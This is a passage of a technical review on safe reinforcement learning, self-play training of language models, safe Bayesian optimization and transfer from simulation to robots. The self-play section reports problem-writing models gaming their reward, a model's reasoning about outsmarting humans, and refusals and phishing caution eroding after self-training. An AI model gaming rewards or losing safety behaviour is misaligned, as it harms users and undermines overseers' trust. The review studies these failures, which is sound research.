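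A generated curriculum would also be hard to make safe on physical hardware. An intervention like CISR's needs trigger states that surround every danger, and engineers would have to define these for environments that the designer has not built yet. Reducing the number of attempts is more practical. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) point out in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* that endless level generation is impractical when a teacher can interact with its student only a limited number of times. Their teacher needs fewer interactions because it builds levels from a summary of the student's abilities and learns partly from synthetic data. They aim to save resources, but fewer attempts on a physical robot would usually also mean fewer failures.

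### What agents gain from rare hazards

The argument for causing these failures is that the finished agent handles unusual conditions better. Akkaya and colleagues tested this on the real hand with a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. A policy trained with ranges set by people averaged 2.7 successful turns, and one trained with ADR for the same length of time averaged 13.3. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the gap is large compared with the standard errors of 1.1 and 3.6.

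The policy could also adapt to damage. When the team disabled a random joint of the simulated hand partway through a trial, failures rose sharply and then declined, although the policy never performed as well as it did with an intact hand.

ACCEL's agents show a similar benefit on rough ground. They succeeded in 65% of episodes on a demanding obstacle course for a two-legged walker, compared with 21% for PLR. On a set of extremely difficult terrains, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 12% and PLR's in 1%. The competing methods did badly in an experiment with more varied terrain, and the paper suggests their agents learned to avoid falling by not trying to walk. Hard conditions therefore help only when the agent can already make some progress in them.

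Rare situations can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a maze in which the cheese is nearly always in the corner. An agent that heads for the corner does as well as one that looks for cheese, except in the few levels where the cheese is elsewhere. When such levels made up 1% of the total, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal, while agents trained with regret-based curricula learned to find the cheese. The curricula selected the levels with the cheese elsewhere because an agent with the wrong goal has high regret there.

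Designing environments to maximize regret can leave out hazards that neither of PAIRED's learners can survive. Both learners get the same low reward when they face such a hazard, so regret is zero and the designer isn't rewarded for including it. The finished agent may then have no practice at limiting the damage.

### Language models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write the problems it trains on. One model plays both proposer and solver, in a loop with four steps:

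1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, that use packages on a list of risky ones, or that give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver sees part of the resulting set of program, input and output, and has to work out the missing part.
4. The computer checks the answer by running code, and the training algorithm updates the model for both roles.

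The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of several attempts that the solver gets right:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 when the solver gets it right once and 0.125 when it gets it right seven times. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

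People supplied one example program, which returns its input unchanged, and no practice problems. The loop raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice was on code. However, training the proposer added only 1.4 points in a test with a related model, where the average was 46.8 when both roles learned and 45.4 when only the solver did. Most of the benefit may therefore not require a proposer that learns to seek out failures.

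By 2026, the approach had spread. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero, another system that starts without human tasks, and Agent0, which extends the method to agents that use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents the same way and reports large gains after the first phase of training, but also technical limits on how long improvement can continue. According to the survey, these loops stay stable only if something controls which problems enter the training set and something outside the model anchors the reward, and they normally collapse when either is missing.

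*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes how, over long runs, the model that writes problems learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated ones that don't help the solver improve. To prevent this, the paper adds a third role, a guide, which scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to the problems the solver is meant to master. In formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every proof, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way for 200 rounds solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts.

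*J-Zero* (2026) extends the loop to tasks that no program can check. A judge model scores the answers, and the problem writer learns to make those scores as low as possible, the same objective that led maze designers to wall off the goal. The judge also learns inside the loop, because a fixed judge could limit how far the solver improves. This makes it harder to identify the outside anchor that the survey describes as essential.

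### Safety after self-training

The greater concern is how the training changes the model, since a wrong answer to a practice problem harms nobody. When Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, it occasionally produced worrying chains of thought. In one, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. A few strange passages are weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but they show that rewarding correct answers does not limit the reasoning that leads to them.

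Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the effect on safety by giving four models harmful requests before and after Absolute Zero training. The first three results columns show the percentage of safe responses on three standard tests, and the last shows how often each model refused to write risky code.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals of risky code |
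|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. This is probably because the practice problems contain nothing a model should refuse, so the reward does nothing to preserve refusals.

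The before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the decline comes from the self-written problems, since training on human-written code problems might have a similar effect. The starting models also had not been trained as assistants, so the decline may be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, is closer to the environment designers because it generates new tasks from its own recent failures. After this training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of risky test situations, up from 39.5%. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Before training, the agent tended to avoid clicking on such sites, but it lost this caution while learning to finish more tasks. But in tests involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, the unsafe share fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

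*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that such effects could build up, since a solver that reaches correct answers through risky reasoning reinforces that reasoning in each round, and nobody corrects it. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes a safeguard for any self-training method that updates a model's weights without an explicit safety constraint, and counts Absolute Zero as one such method. In CMDP terms, Absolute Zero maximizes a reward with no limit on failures by the finished model or earlier versions.

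## Tuning without unprotected trials

CISR's Bayesian search can test any curriculum because the interventions protect the student under every one. Many machines have no such safeguard, and a drone with bad controller settings crashes. For these machines, the search itself has to avoid dangerous settings from the first trial, which is the aim of safe Bayesian optimization. Where it succeeds, tuning adds no failures to the whole-project count, and engineers can tune the machine they intend to use instead of a disposable copy.

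These methods usually adjust a few numbers in a controller that engineers have already designed, such as how strongly a drone reacts when it drifts off course. With so few numbers to set, a search may need only a few dozen trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimization and distinguishes two approaches. Constrained optimization allows unsafe trials as long as the final setting is safe, while safe optimization requires every trial to be safe.

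### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Engineers first give it at least one setting they know to be safe, even if it performs poorly. They also choose a safety measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a threshold $h$ that the measure must not fall below. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

1. It fits the kind of statistical model that CISR's search uses, here to predict the safety measure at any untried setting $x$, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$.
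2. It calculates a lower and an upper bound, $\mu(x)\pm\beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is.
3. It counts a setting as safe only if the lower bound clears the threshold, so that $\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge h$.
4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe. It picks the one with the most uncertain outcome.
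5. It runs the trial and adds the result to the data.

The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the results at different settings as correlated random quantities. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the results at any two settings. It includes a length scale, which determines how quickly the correlation fades the further apart the settings are.

Suppose the warehouse company wants its robot to walk faster. The safety measure is the robot's margin, meaning how many more degrees it could have leaned at its worst moment before falling, and the threshold is zero. The engineers know that 0.5 metres per second is safe, and a trial at that speed gives a margin of 12 degrees. Their model has a prior mean of 0 degrees, a prior standard deviation of 10 degrees, a length scale of 0.5 metres per second and no measurement error. With $\beta=2$, the predictions are as follows.

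| Speed (m/s) | Predicted margin after the first trial | Lower bound | Predicted margin after a second trial at 0.7 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | −1.0 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | −5.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 7.3 | −8.6 | 3.4 | −3.5 |

After the first trial, SafeOpt may try 0.6 or 0.7 but not 0.8, although the model predicts a comfortable margin there. It tries 0.7, the more uncertain of the two, and measures 9 degrees. With this result, it can also try 0.8 and 0.9. The search continues until no trial inside the safe set could enlarge the set or improve on the best setting found so far. SafeOpt will not reach a better setting that lies on the far side of a dangerous region.

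If $\beta$ is large enough, then with a chosen probability, such as 99%, the true safety measure stays within the bounds at every setting in every round, and no trial is unsafe. In the example, with a $\beta$ of 3, the lower bound for 0.7 metres per second would have been just below zero, so the robot would have had to try 0.6 first.

### Tuning a drone in flight

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety measures at once and used it to tune a real quadrotor, a small four-propeller drone. The drone had to move one metre sideways, and a motion-capture system recorded five seconds of each flight.

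In one experiment, SafeOpt tuned the two numbers of a simple drone controller over a range that included values certain to cause a crash. It started from a poor but stable setting, and any setting that performed significantly worse than that counted as unsafe. In 30 trials, it tried no unsafe settings and found a setting that gave a fast, smooth response.

In an experiment with a more advanced controller, the team again defined safety by performance alone, this time measured by how closely the drone followed its target position. Aggressive settings do well on this measure, so the algorithm classified them as safe. But they also amplify sensor noise, and the team stopped the experiment after a serious crash. When they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed, the algorithm stayed within safe settings. They then tuned the drone to fly in a circle at one metre per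 second, and used those results to raise the speed safely to 1.8.

The crash did not contradict SafeOpt's guarantee, which covers only the quantities engineers choose to measure, but it still belongs in the count for the whole project. The team saw it under an earlier definition of safety, so someone who read only about the final experiments would conclude that tuning the advanced controller had caused no failures.

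The experiments also departed from the theory by setting $\beta$ to 2, because the value required for the safety guarantee can be too cautious to be practical. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole series. If each trial had an independent 1% chance of failure, a series of 30 would have a 26% chance of at least one failure.

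They also chose the model's length scales and expected noise by hand and kept them fixed. Fitting these values to the data during the search can produce bounds that don't contain the true function. Choosing them in advance takes some intuition about the machine, which engineers usually get from experience with similar machines.

### A guarantee that depends on an unknown number

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that such departures undermine the whole method. SafeOpt is meant for problems in which any violation is very costly and safety has to hold from the first trial. Engineers therefore cannot have an earlier tuning phase in which they try different values of $\beta$ and watch for accidents. They need the right value before they start, and the theory gives it as

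$$\beta_t=B+R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}\Big[\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)-\ln\delta\Big]}\ .$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the model, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $K_t$ contains the correlations between the settings tried so far. Engineers can choose, calculate or estimate all of these, but $B$ is harder to determine. It is the norm of the unknown safety function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures the function's complexity. It is large when the function varies more sharply than expected from the kernel.

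Mathematicians understand this quantity well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper limit for it from what engineers typically know about a machine. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that the complexity calculated from a finite set of measurements is generally an underestimate. A function can match every measurement and still drop sharply between them.

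To the team's knowledge, every implementation had therefore replaced the guaranteed $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. For a function with complexity 10, the formula gives a $\beta$ above 10. According to Stenger and colleagues, constants are still the norm and often invalidate the guarantee, even when they produce usefully cautious behaviour.

Fiedler and colleagues tested $\beta=2$ on 100 artificial functions with complexity 10, drawing 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. On average, the function left the supposed safety band somewhere in 27% of cases, but this rate varied very widely between functions. The test was demanding because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold.

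They then ran the search itself on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. One version of SafeOpt used $\beta=2$, and three others calculated $\beta$ from the formula, each with a different assumed complexity. The table also includes LoSBO, the team's alternative. Final performance measures how far the search progressed from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

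| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, complexity assumed to be 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true complexity of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, complexity assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
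| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. If the warehouse company tuned fifty different robots this way, it could expect violations on about two of them at the average rate and about fourteen at the worst rate. These rates come from artificial functions, so the rate for real robots could be higher or lower. Still, the experiment shows that the usual constant can fail badly even when the kernel is exactly right.

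Overestimating the complexity is also a poor solution, because it makes the search more likely to stall. With the correct value, SafeOpt had no violations, but in nearly a third of runs the bounds were so wide that the search never started. With twice the correct value, this happened in more than two-thirds of runs. An engineer whose search has stalled will be tempted to lower $\beta$ until the machine starts to explore.

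Fiedler and colleagues point out that finding a good constant by trial and error and then running SafeOpt with it is essentially a different algorithm. The final run may have no violations, but a published count of that run alone would omit any that occurred while the engineer was tuning the constant.

### Limiting how fast the safety measure can change

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps SafeOpt's search but determines safety differently. Engineers give it two numbers. $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most the safety measure can change for each unit of change in the setting, and $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. After a trial at setting $x_t$ gives the result $y_t$, LoSBO adds every setting $x$ for which

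$$y_t-E-L\,|x-x_t|\ \ge\ h .$$

Suppose the walking robot's margin changes by at most 40 degrees per metre per second, and measurements are accurate to one degree. If the measured margin is 12 degrees at 0.5 metres per second, the true margin at 0.7 is at least 12 − 1 − 8 = 3 degrees. At 0.8, the same calculation gives −1, so LoSBO doesn't try that speed yet.

If $L$ and $E$ are correct and the first setting is safe, every trial is guaranteed to be safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so engineers can adjust $\beta$ freely, even during the search, without causing a violation. They therefore don't need a dangerous tuning phase to find $\beta$. The team has not proved that LoSBO explores as thoroughly as SafeOpt, though it performed better in their experiments.

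The experiments gave LoSBO information that engineers would not have. To set $L$, the team evaluated each artificial function on a fine grid, including its unsafe regions, and added 10% to the steepest slope. On a real machine, this would mean trying the settings the method is supposed to avoid. The versions of SafeOpt that used the true complexity had a similar advantage.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) rules out estimating $L$ from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. It suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating $L$ is easier than estimating complexity, since an engineer can judge whether a maximum slope is plausible. But if the estimate comes from a simulator, LoSBO's guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy.

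Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that finding $L$ is about as hard as finding the complexity. They also note that safety measures tend to change most abruptly where a system becomes unsafe. Their example is a system that multiplies its state by a number $a$ at each step, which slowly settles down when $a=0.9999$ but grows without limit when $a=1.0001$. An $L$ large enough to cover such an abrupt change would restrict LoSBO to tiny steps, and a smaller $L$ would void the guarantee.

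LoSBO has nevertheless worked on a real car. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended it to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test vehicle, which drove one lap of a track for each setting. The controller improved, and the car never left the track or broke any other limit. An earlier study had used safe Bayesian optimization to tune a single number on a race car and reported some violations, which Stenger and colleagues attribute to wrong settings in the Gaussian process.

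### Estimating complexity from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep SafeOpt's formula but estimate the complexity as the search proceeds. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the complexity of each. It can discard roughly the highest 8% of these values, and it uses the highest remaining value as its limit. A neural network trained on artificial functions sets a minimum for this limit as an extra precaution. With more measurements, the random functions resemble the true one more closely, and the estimate becomes more precise.

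In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. In a comparison with SafeOpt on a function whose true complexity was 5, the new method found the best setting without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a complexity of 1, and failed to find the best setting in the available time when it assumed 25. The new method also tuned two numbers in the controller of a real pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging an arm, and all 30 trials were safe.

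The guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. With the team's settings, it says with 99% confidence that a search has at least about an 89% chance of avoiding violations. This would permit violations in as many as five or six searches out of fifty, although the experiments suggest the actual rate is much lower.

The guarantee also assumes that the real safety function is a typical member of the same random family as the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the process by which nature produces such functions, so the assumption is a prior belief about the machine. Their 2024 method assumed that the average complexity of the random functions exceeds the true complexity, and it had a guarantee for the estimate but not for the safety of the resulting search.

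The team also had to choose the length scale (0.1 in most experiments, 0.2 on the pendulum), the range of the random functions' coefficients, and the size of the regions that the algorithm examines separately. In the simulated robot tasks, they began with policies that had already been trained in a simulator without any safety guarantee.

More recent methods also require prior knowledge. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) presents a SafeOpt-style search that assumes the complexity is known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes uncertainty differently but still starts from settings that engineers know to be safe. Some such requirement is unavoidable because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, no policy can be certified safe without assumptions about how the unknown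 system behaves.

### SafeOpt on a grinding machine

In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) found that a tuning method designed to prevent constraint violations can cause more of them than one that permits them. They tuned the axis drive of an industrial grinding machine, the motor system that moves the grinding wheel. The controller has to position the wheel quickly and accurately, but settings that are too aggressive make the system unstable.

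Their own method uses constrained optimization. For each setting, it calculates how much improvement to expect over the best result so far and multiplies this by the probability that the setting meets the safety limit:

$$\text{score}(x)=P\big(g(x)\le g_{\text{max}}\big)\times\text{expected improvement}(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is a measure such as how far the wheel overshoots its target, and $g_{\text{max}}$ is the limit. A risky setting gets a lower score, but the method may still try it if the expected improvement is large enough.

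In simulation, SafeOpt violated the limit five times with tuned hyperparameters, more often than the constrained method, and never with fixed ones. These are small numbers from one simulated machine, but they are consistent with Berkenkamp and colleagues' warning about fitting the model during a search. A few early trials with similar results can make the safety measure look smoother than it is. The fitted length scale is then too long, the bounds are too narrow, and SafeOpt treats dangerous settings as safe. The constrained method uses a similar model, but a wrong model is a bigger problem for SafeOpt because its entire safety guarantee depends on the bounds.

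Fixing hyperparameters in advance avoids this problem only if the chosen values are good. Stenger and colleagues report that many studies of safe optimization fix them this way, but that it is not always clear how to choose the values for a truly unknown machine.

The constrained method also depends on knowing which settings are dangerous. On the real machine, Khosravi and colleagues added a procedure that detects the critical gains, the controller settings at which the machine becomes unstable, and penalized settings close to them. They found these unsafe settings by experiment, so a whole-project count should include those experiments. For machines that can survive a few mistakes, Stenger and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which engineers set a failure budget, a maximum number of violations for the whole search. This lets engineers state in advance how many violations the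 tuning phase may involve.

### Adjusting settings during a single run

SafeOpt and its successors still run a series of trials, one for each setting. Some reinforcement learning methods adjust safety settings while a single agent trains, so they need no separate trial learners. Simmer, the method that Sootla and colleagues propose as an alternative to CISR, adjusts the safety budget, which is the total cost an agent may incur in an episode. Leaving out a discount factor, the budget that remains after each step is

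$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t),\qquad z_0=d .$$

Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of the latest action, and $d$ is the budget at the start of the episode. The agent receives $z_t$ along with its sensor readings, so it can learn to act more carefully when little of the budget is left. A negative $z_t$ means the agent has exceeded the budget.

Because the budget is part of what the agent observes, Simmer can change $d$ during training without restarting. For example, if the real limit is 25, Simmer might start with a budget of 5 and raise it gradually. An inexperienced agent that exceeded the initial budget by 10 would still be within the real limit. But Simmer doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within that limit, since an untrained agent could overshoot by much more.

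Sootla and colleagues offer two ways to schedule the budget. One is a feedback controller that keeps training close to a planned sequence of budgets. The other is a small reinforcement learner that raises, lowers or leaves the budget unchanged depending on how safely the agent has behaved. In their experiments, the schedules made training safer than a fixed budget did with the same algorithms.

Both versions have their own settings. The feedback controller needs a planned sequence and values for how strongly to correct deviations from it, and the scheduling learner needs a learning rate and a reward. The discount factor can also matter, as it did for one of the algorithms Tomilin and colleagues compared. If engineers find suitable values by training several agents, those agents are trial learners, even though Simmer trains only one.

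*Meta SAC-Lag* goes further by adjusting several of its own settings. The algorithm penalizes unsafe behaviour once the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Engineers normally have to tune this threshold by hand, and a poor choice can lead to a poor policy. *Meta SAC-Lag* treats the threshold, and the setting for how randomly the agent acts, as quantities to learn. If $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $\eta$ is these settings, each round of training has two updates:

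$$\theta'=\theta-a\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\eta),\qquad \eta'=\eta-b\,\nabla_\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\theta').$$

The first is an ordinary learning step with the current settings, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that training reduces and $a$ is the learning rate. The second evaluates the updated policy with another objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$, calculates how a small change in the settings would have affected the result, and moves the settings in the direction that would have improved it.

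In five simulated tasks, *Meta SAC-Lag* matched or outperformed similar algorithms that adjust only the penalty. It also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee into a cup without spilling, while limiting the arm's effort. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, though on a task where failure does little damage. The method does not make the first attempts safe, because its updates respond to risk only after the agent has gathered some evidence of it.

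*Meta SAC-Lag* reduces manual tuning without eliminating it. Engineers still have to choose the settings' starting values, the learning rate $b$ used to update them, and the objective used to evaluate them. If $b$ is too small, an unsafe threshold can persist for much of training, and if it is too large, the threshold can oscillate. These choices may matter less than the threshold itself, in which case engineers could reuse the same values on a new robot. To find out, they would have to train agents with a wide range of values, including bad ones, and see how many fail.

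## Running the trials in simulation first

Engineers who want to see how an agent fails under bad settings usually train it in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt anyone or damage equipment. They can train thousands of trial agents this way before risking a real machine. The project's safety then depends on how well the simulator matches the real world and on what happens when the chosen policy first runs on hardware.

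### From the simulator to the machine

A typical project goes through five steps and then repeats them:

1. Engineers measure the machine and build a simulator of it.
2. They train many trial learners in the simulator and discard them.
3. They choose the training process or policy that scored best.
4. They test it on hardware in stages, removing protection as the results allow.
5. They compare real results with simulated ones, correct the simulator and start again.

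Real failures can happen in steps 1 and 4. In step 1, for example, engineers may make a car skid to measure its grip. Failures can also happen later, if the machine keeps learning on hardware or encounters something new in use.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real failures. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves chess pieces. One version of its policy first trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations, and another skipped this step. After both trained on 128 real demonstrations, the version with simulated training succeeded in 18 of 25 real trials, and the other succeeded in 2. With only 32 real demonstrations, the version with simulated training succeeded 7 times, and the other never gripped the piece.

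Moving a policy from simulation to hardware still causes problems. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. Every policy had solved its task in simulation but did worse on the real machine. The arm found the cube it was meant to lift but often failed to grasp it, and the car often drove past its parking spot.

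Further training on the real robot can make a policy worse before it gets better. The learning algorithm includes a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward an action will bring. A critic trained in the simulator overrates some actions on the real robot. Training shifts the policy towards those actions, which lead to situations where the critic is even less accurate. The team's main remedy was to update the critic 20 times for each update of the policy. If each update removes a tenth of the critic's remaining error, 20 updates leave about 12% of the original error. With this change and a lower learning rate for the policy, the arm achieved an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes. Without both changes, none of the three robots improved.

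As and colleagues did some of their tuning in simulation, where trial learners could not break anything. To choose how often the critic should learn, they tried eight values on two simulated robots with five random seeds each, for a total of 80 trial learners. The runs on real robots needed people to reset the robots and keep them safe, and the team describes failures but does not count them. In one experiment, later runs reused recordings from earlier ones and learned faster, so a trial learner's mistakes on hardware can save later learners from repeating some of them.

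### What a clean simulated record proves

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent simulated episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate in the simulator is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

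The bound applies only to the simulator. Suppose the warehouse robot has this clean record, but in 1% of real episodes it has to cross a wet floor, and the simulator contains no wet floors. If the robot falls in half of those episodes, then in 10,000 real episodes it would fall about 50 times on wet floors and at most about three times elsewhere. A million clean simulated episodes would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the robot would still fall on wet floors in 0.5% of real episodes.

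As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a general version of this point. For a policy $\pi$, they show that

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

$C$ is the expected total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. $L$ limits how sharply future cost can change between nearby states. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction multiplies the average error by $99L$, so small errors at each step can allow a large difference in total cost. More simulated episodes improve the estimate of $C_{\text{sim}}$ but give no information about $D$, which engineers can measure only with data from the real machine.

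Two recent projects measured the gap between simulated and real success rates for robot arms, and their results differ in direction. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object into a bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock away. *SO-101 Bench* therefore recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds. But in *F4R* (2026), which tested 24 policies in 20 real and 100 simulated trials each, the simulated rates were often too low. One policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 80% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones. Engineers therefore can't safely treat a simulated rate as an upper or lower limit unless they have checked that simulator on that kind of task.

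Simulators are better at ranking policies. The comparisons in *SO-101 Bench* carried over to the real arm, and the correlation between real and simulated success in *F4R* was 0.76. This helps an outer search, which only has to find the best candidate. But simulation can still hide important differences between policies. The team that trained the race car and the four-legged robot compared policies trained in 128 and in 8,192 randomized worlds. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real four-legged robot, the one trained in 128 worlds was less stable and earned much less reward.

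### Staged tests on hardware

Only real trials can measure the real failure rate, and the $3/n$ bound gives the number needed. The warehouse company could arrange these trials in stages so that it finds the most frequent failures in the most protected stage.

| Stage | Clean episodes required | Upper bound on real fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| In a harness | 30 | 10% |
| On a padded floor | 300 | 1% |
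| In the warehouse, without people nearby | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy that would fall in 10% of episodes has only a 4% chance of passing the first stage. One that would fall in 1% has a 74% chance of passing the first stage, but only a 5% chance of passing the second. If the engineers stop at the first fall, each attempt at a stage causes at most one fall.

The bounds hold only if each stage resembles the work the robot will do. A padded hall without wet floors, like a simulator, can differ from the real workplace. The engineers also have to restart the count whenever they correct the simulator and retrain, because retraining produces a new policy. Three rounds of correction could therefore require three sets of tests, and every fall in them counts as part of the tuning phase.

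### Searches that exploit simulator errors

A large search is more likely than a small one to find a policy that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. Suppose one training process in a thousand produces a robot that slides forward by pushing its foot through the simulated floor. The company has a 5% chance of getting such a robot if it tries fifty processes, and a 99% chance if it tries 5,000. If sliding is faster than walking, the search will rank that robot first.

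Retesting in the same simulator with new random seeds can expose selection bias, but it can't expose a robot that exploits a simulator error, because that robot gets the same high score every time.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe one case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). An evolutionary search was meant to design a mechanism for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, with as little strain as possible. It found designs that produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the program recorded them as zero. These designs got perfect scores, but such forces would have been deadly on a real aircraft.

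The error could come from the difficulty of modelling the race car's tyres rather than from a programming bug. Training the car to park as quickly as possible probably pushes the policy towards speeds where the simulated grip is least accurate, which would explain why the car overshoots on a real track.

One defence is to train in many simulated worlds with different physical properties, as OpenAI did for its robot hand with automatic domain randomization. A policy that relies on one exact value for friction will then fail in most of them. As and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee safety, because training limits the average cost over all the worlds, and the real one may be worse than average. Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty wherever the simulated worlds disagree:

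$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary safety cost, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the training is. To calculate $v$, the program simulates the same action in several worlds and adds up the variances of the resulting states. For a fast turn, $v$ is small if the car ends up in nearly the same place in every world, and large if it stays on course in some worlds and skids in others. Training discourages turns with a large $v$. Eight worlds were enough to keep the cost within its limit on three simulated tasks, with little extra computing time.

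The team tested the whole pipeline on a race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Training a policy took 5 million or 200 million simulated steps, depending on the algorithm, and less than an hour on one graphics processor. The team then ran each policy in five real trials on the car or ten on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary randomization stayed within the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit on both, and the robot never fell.

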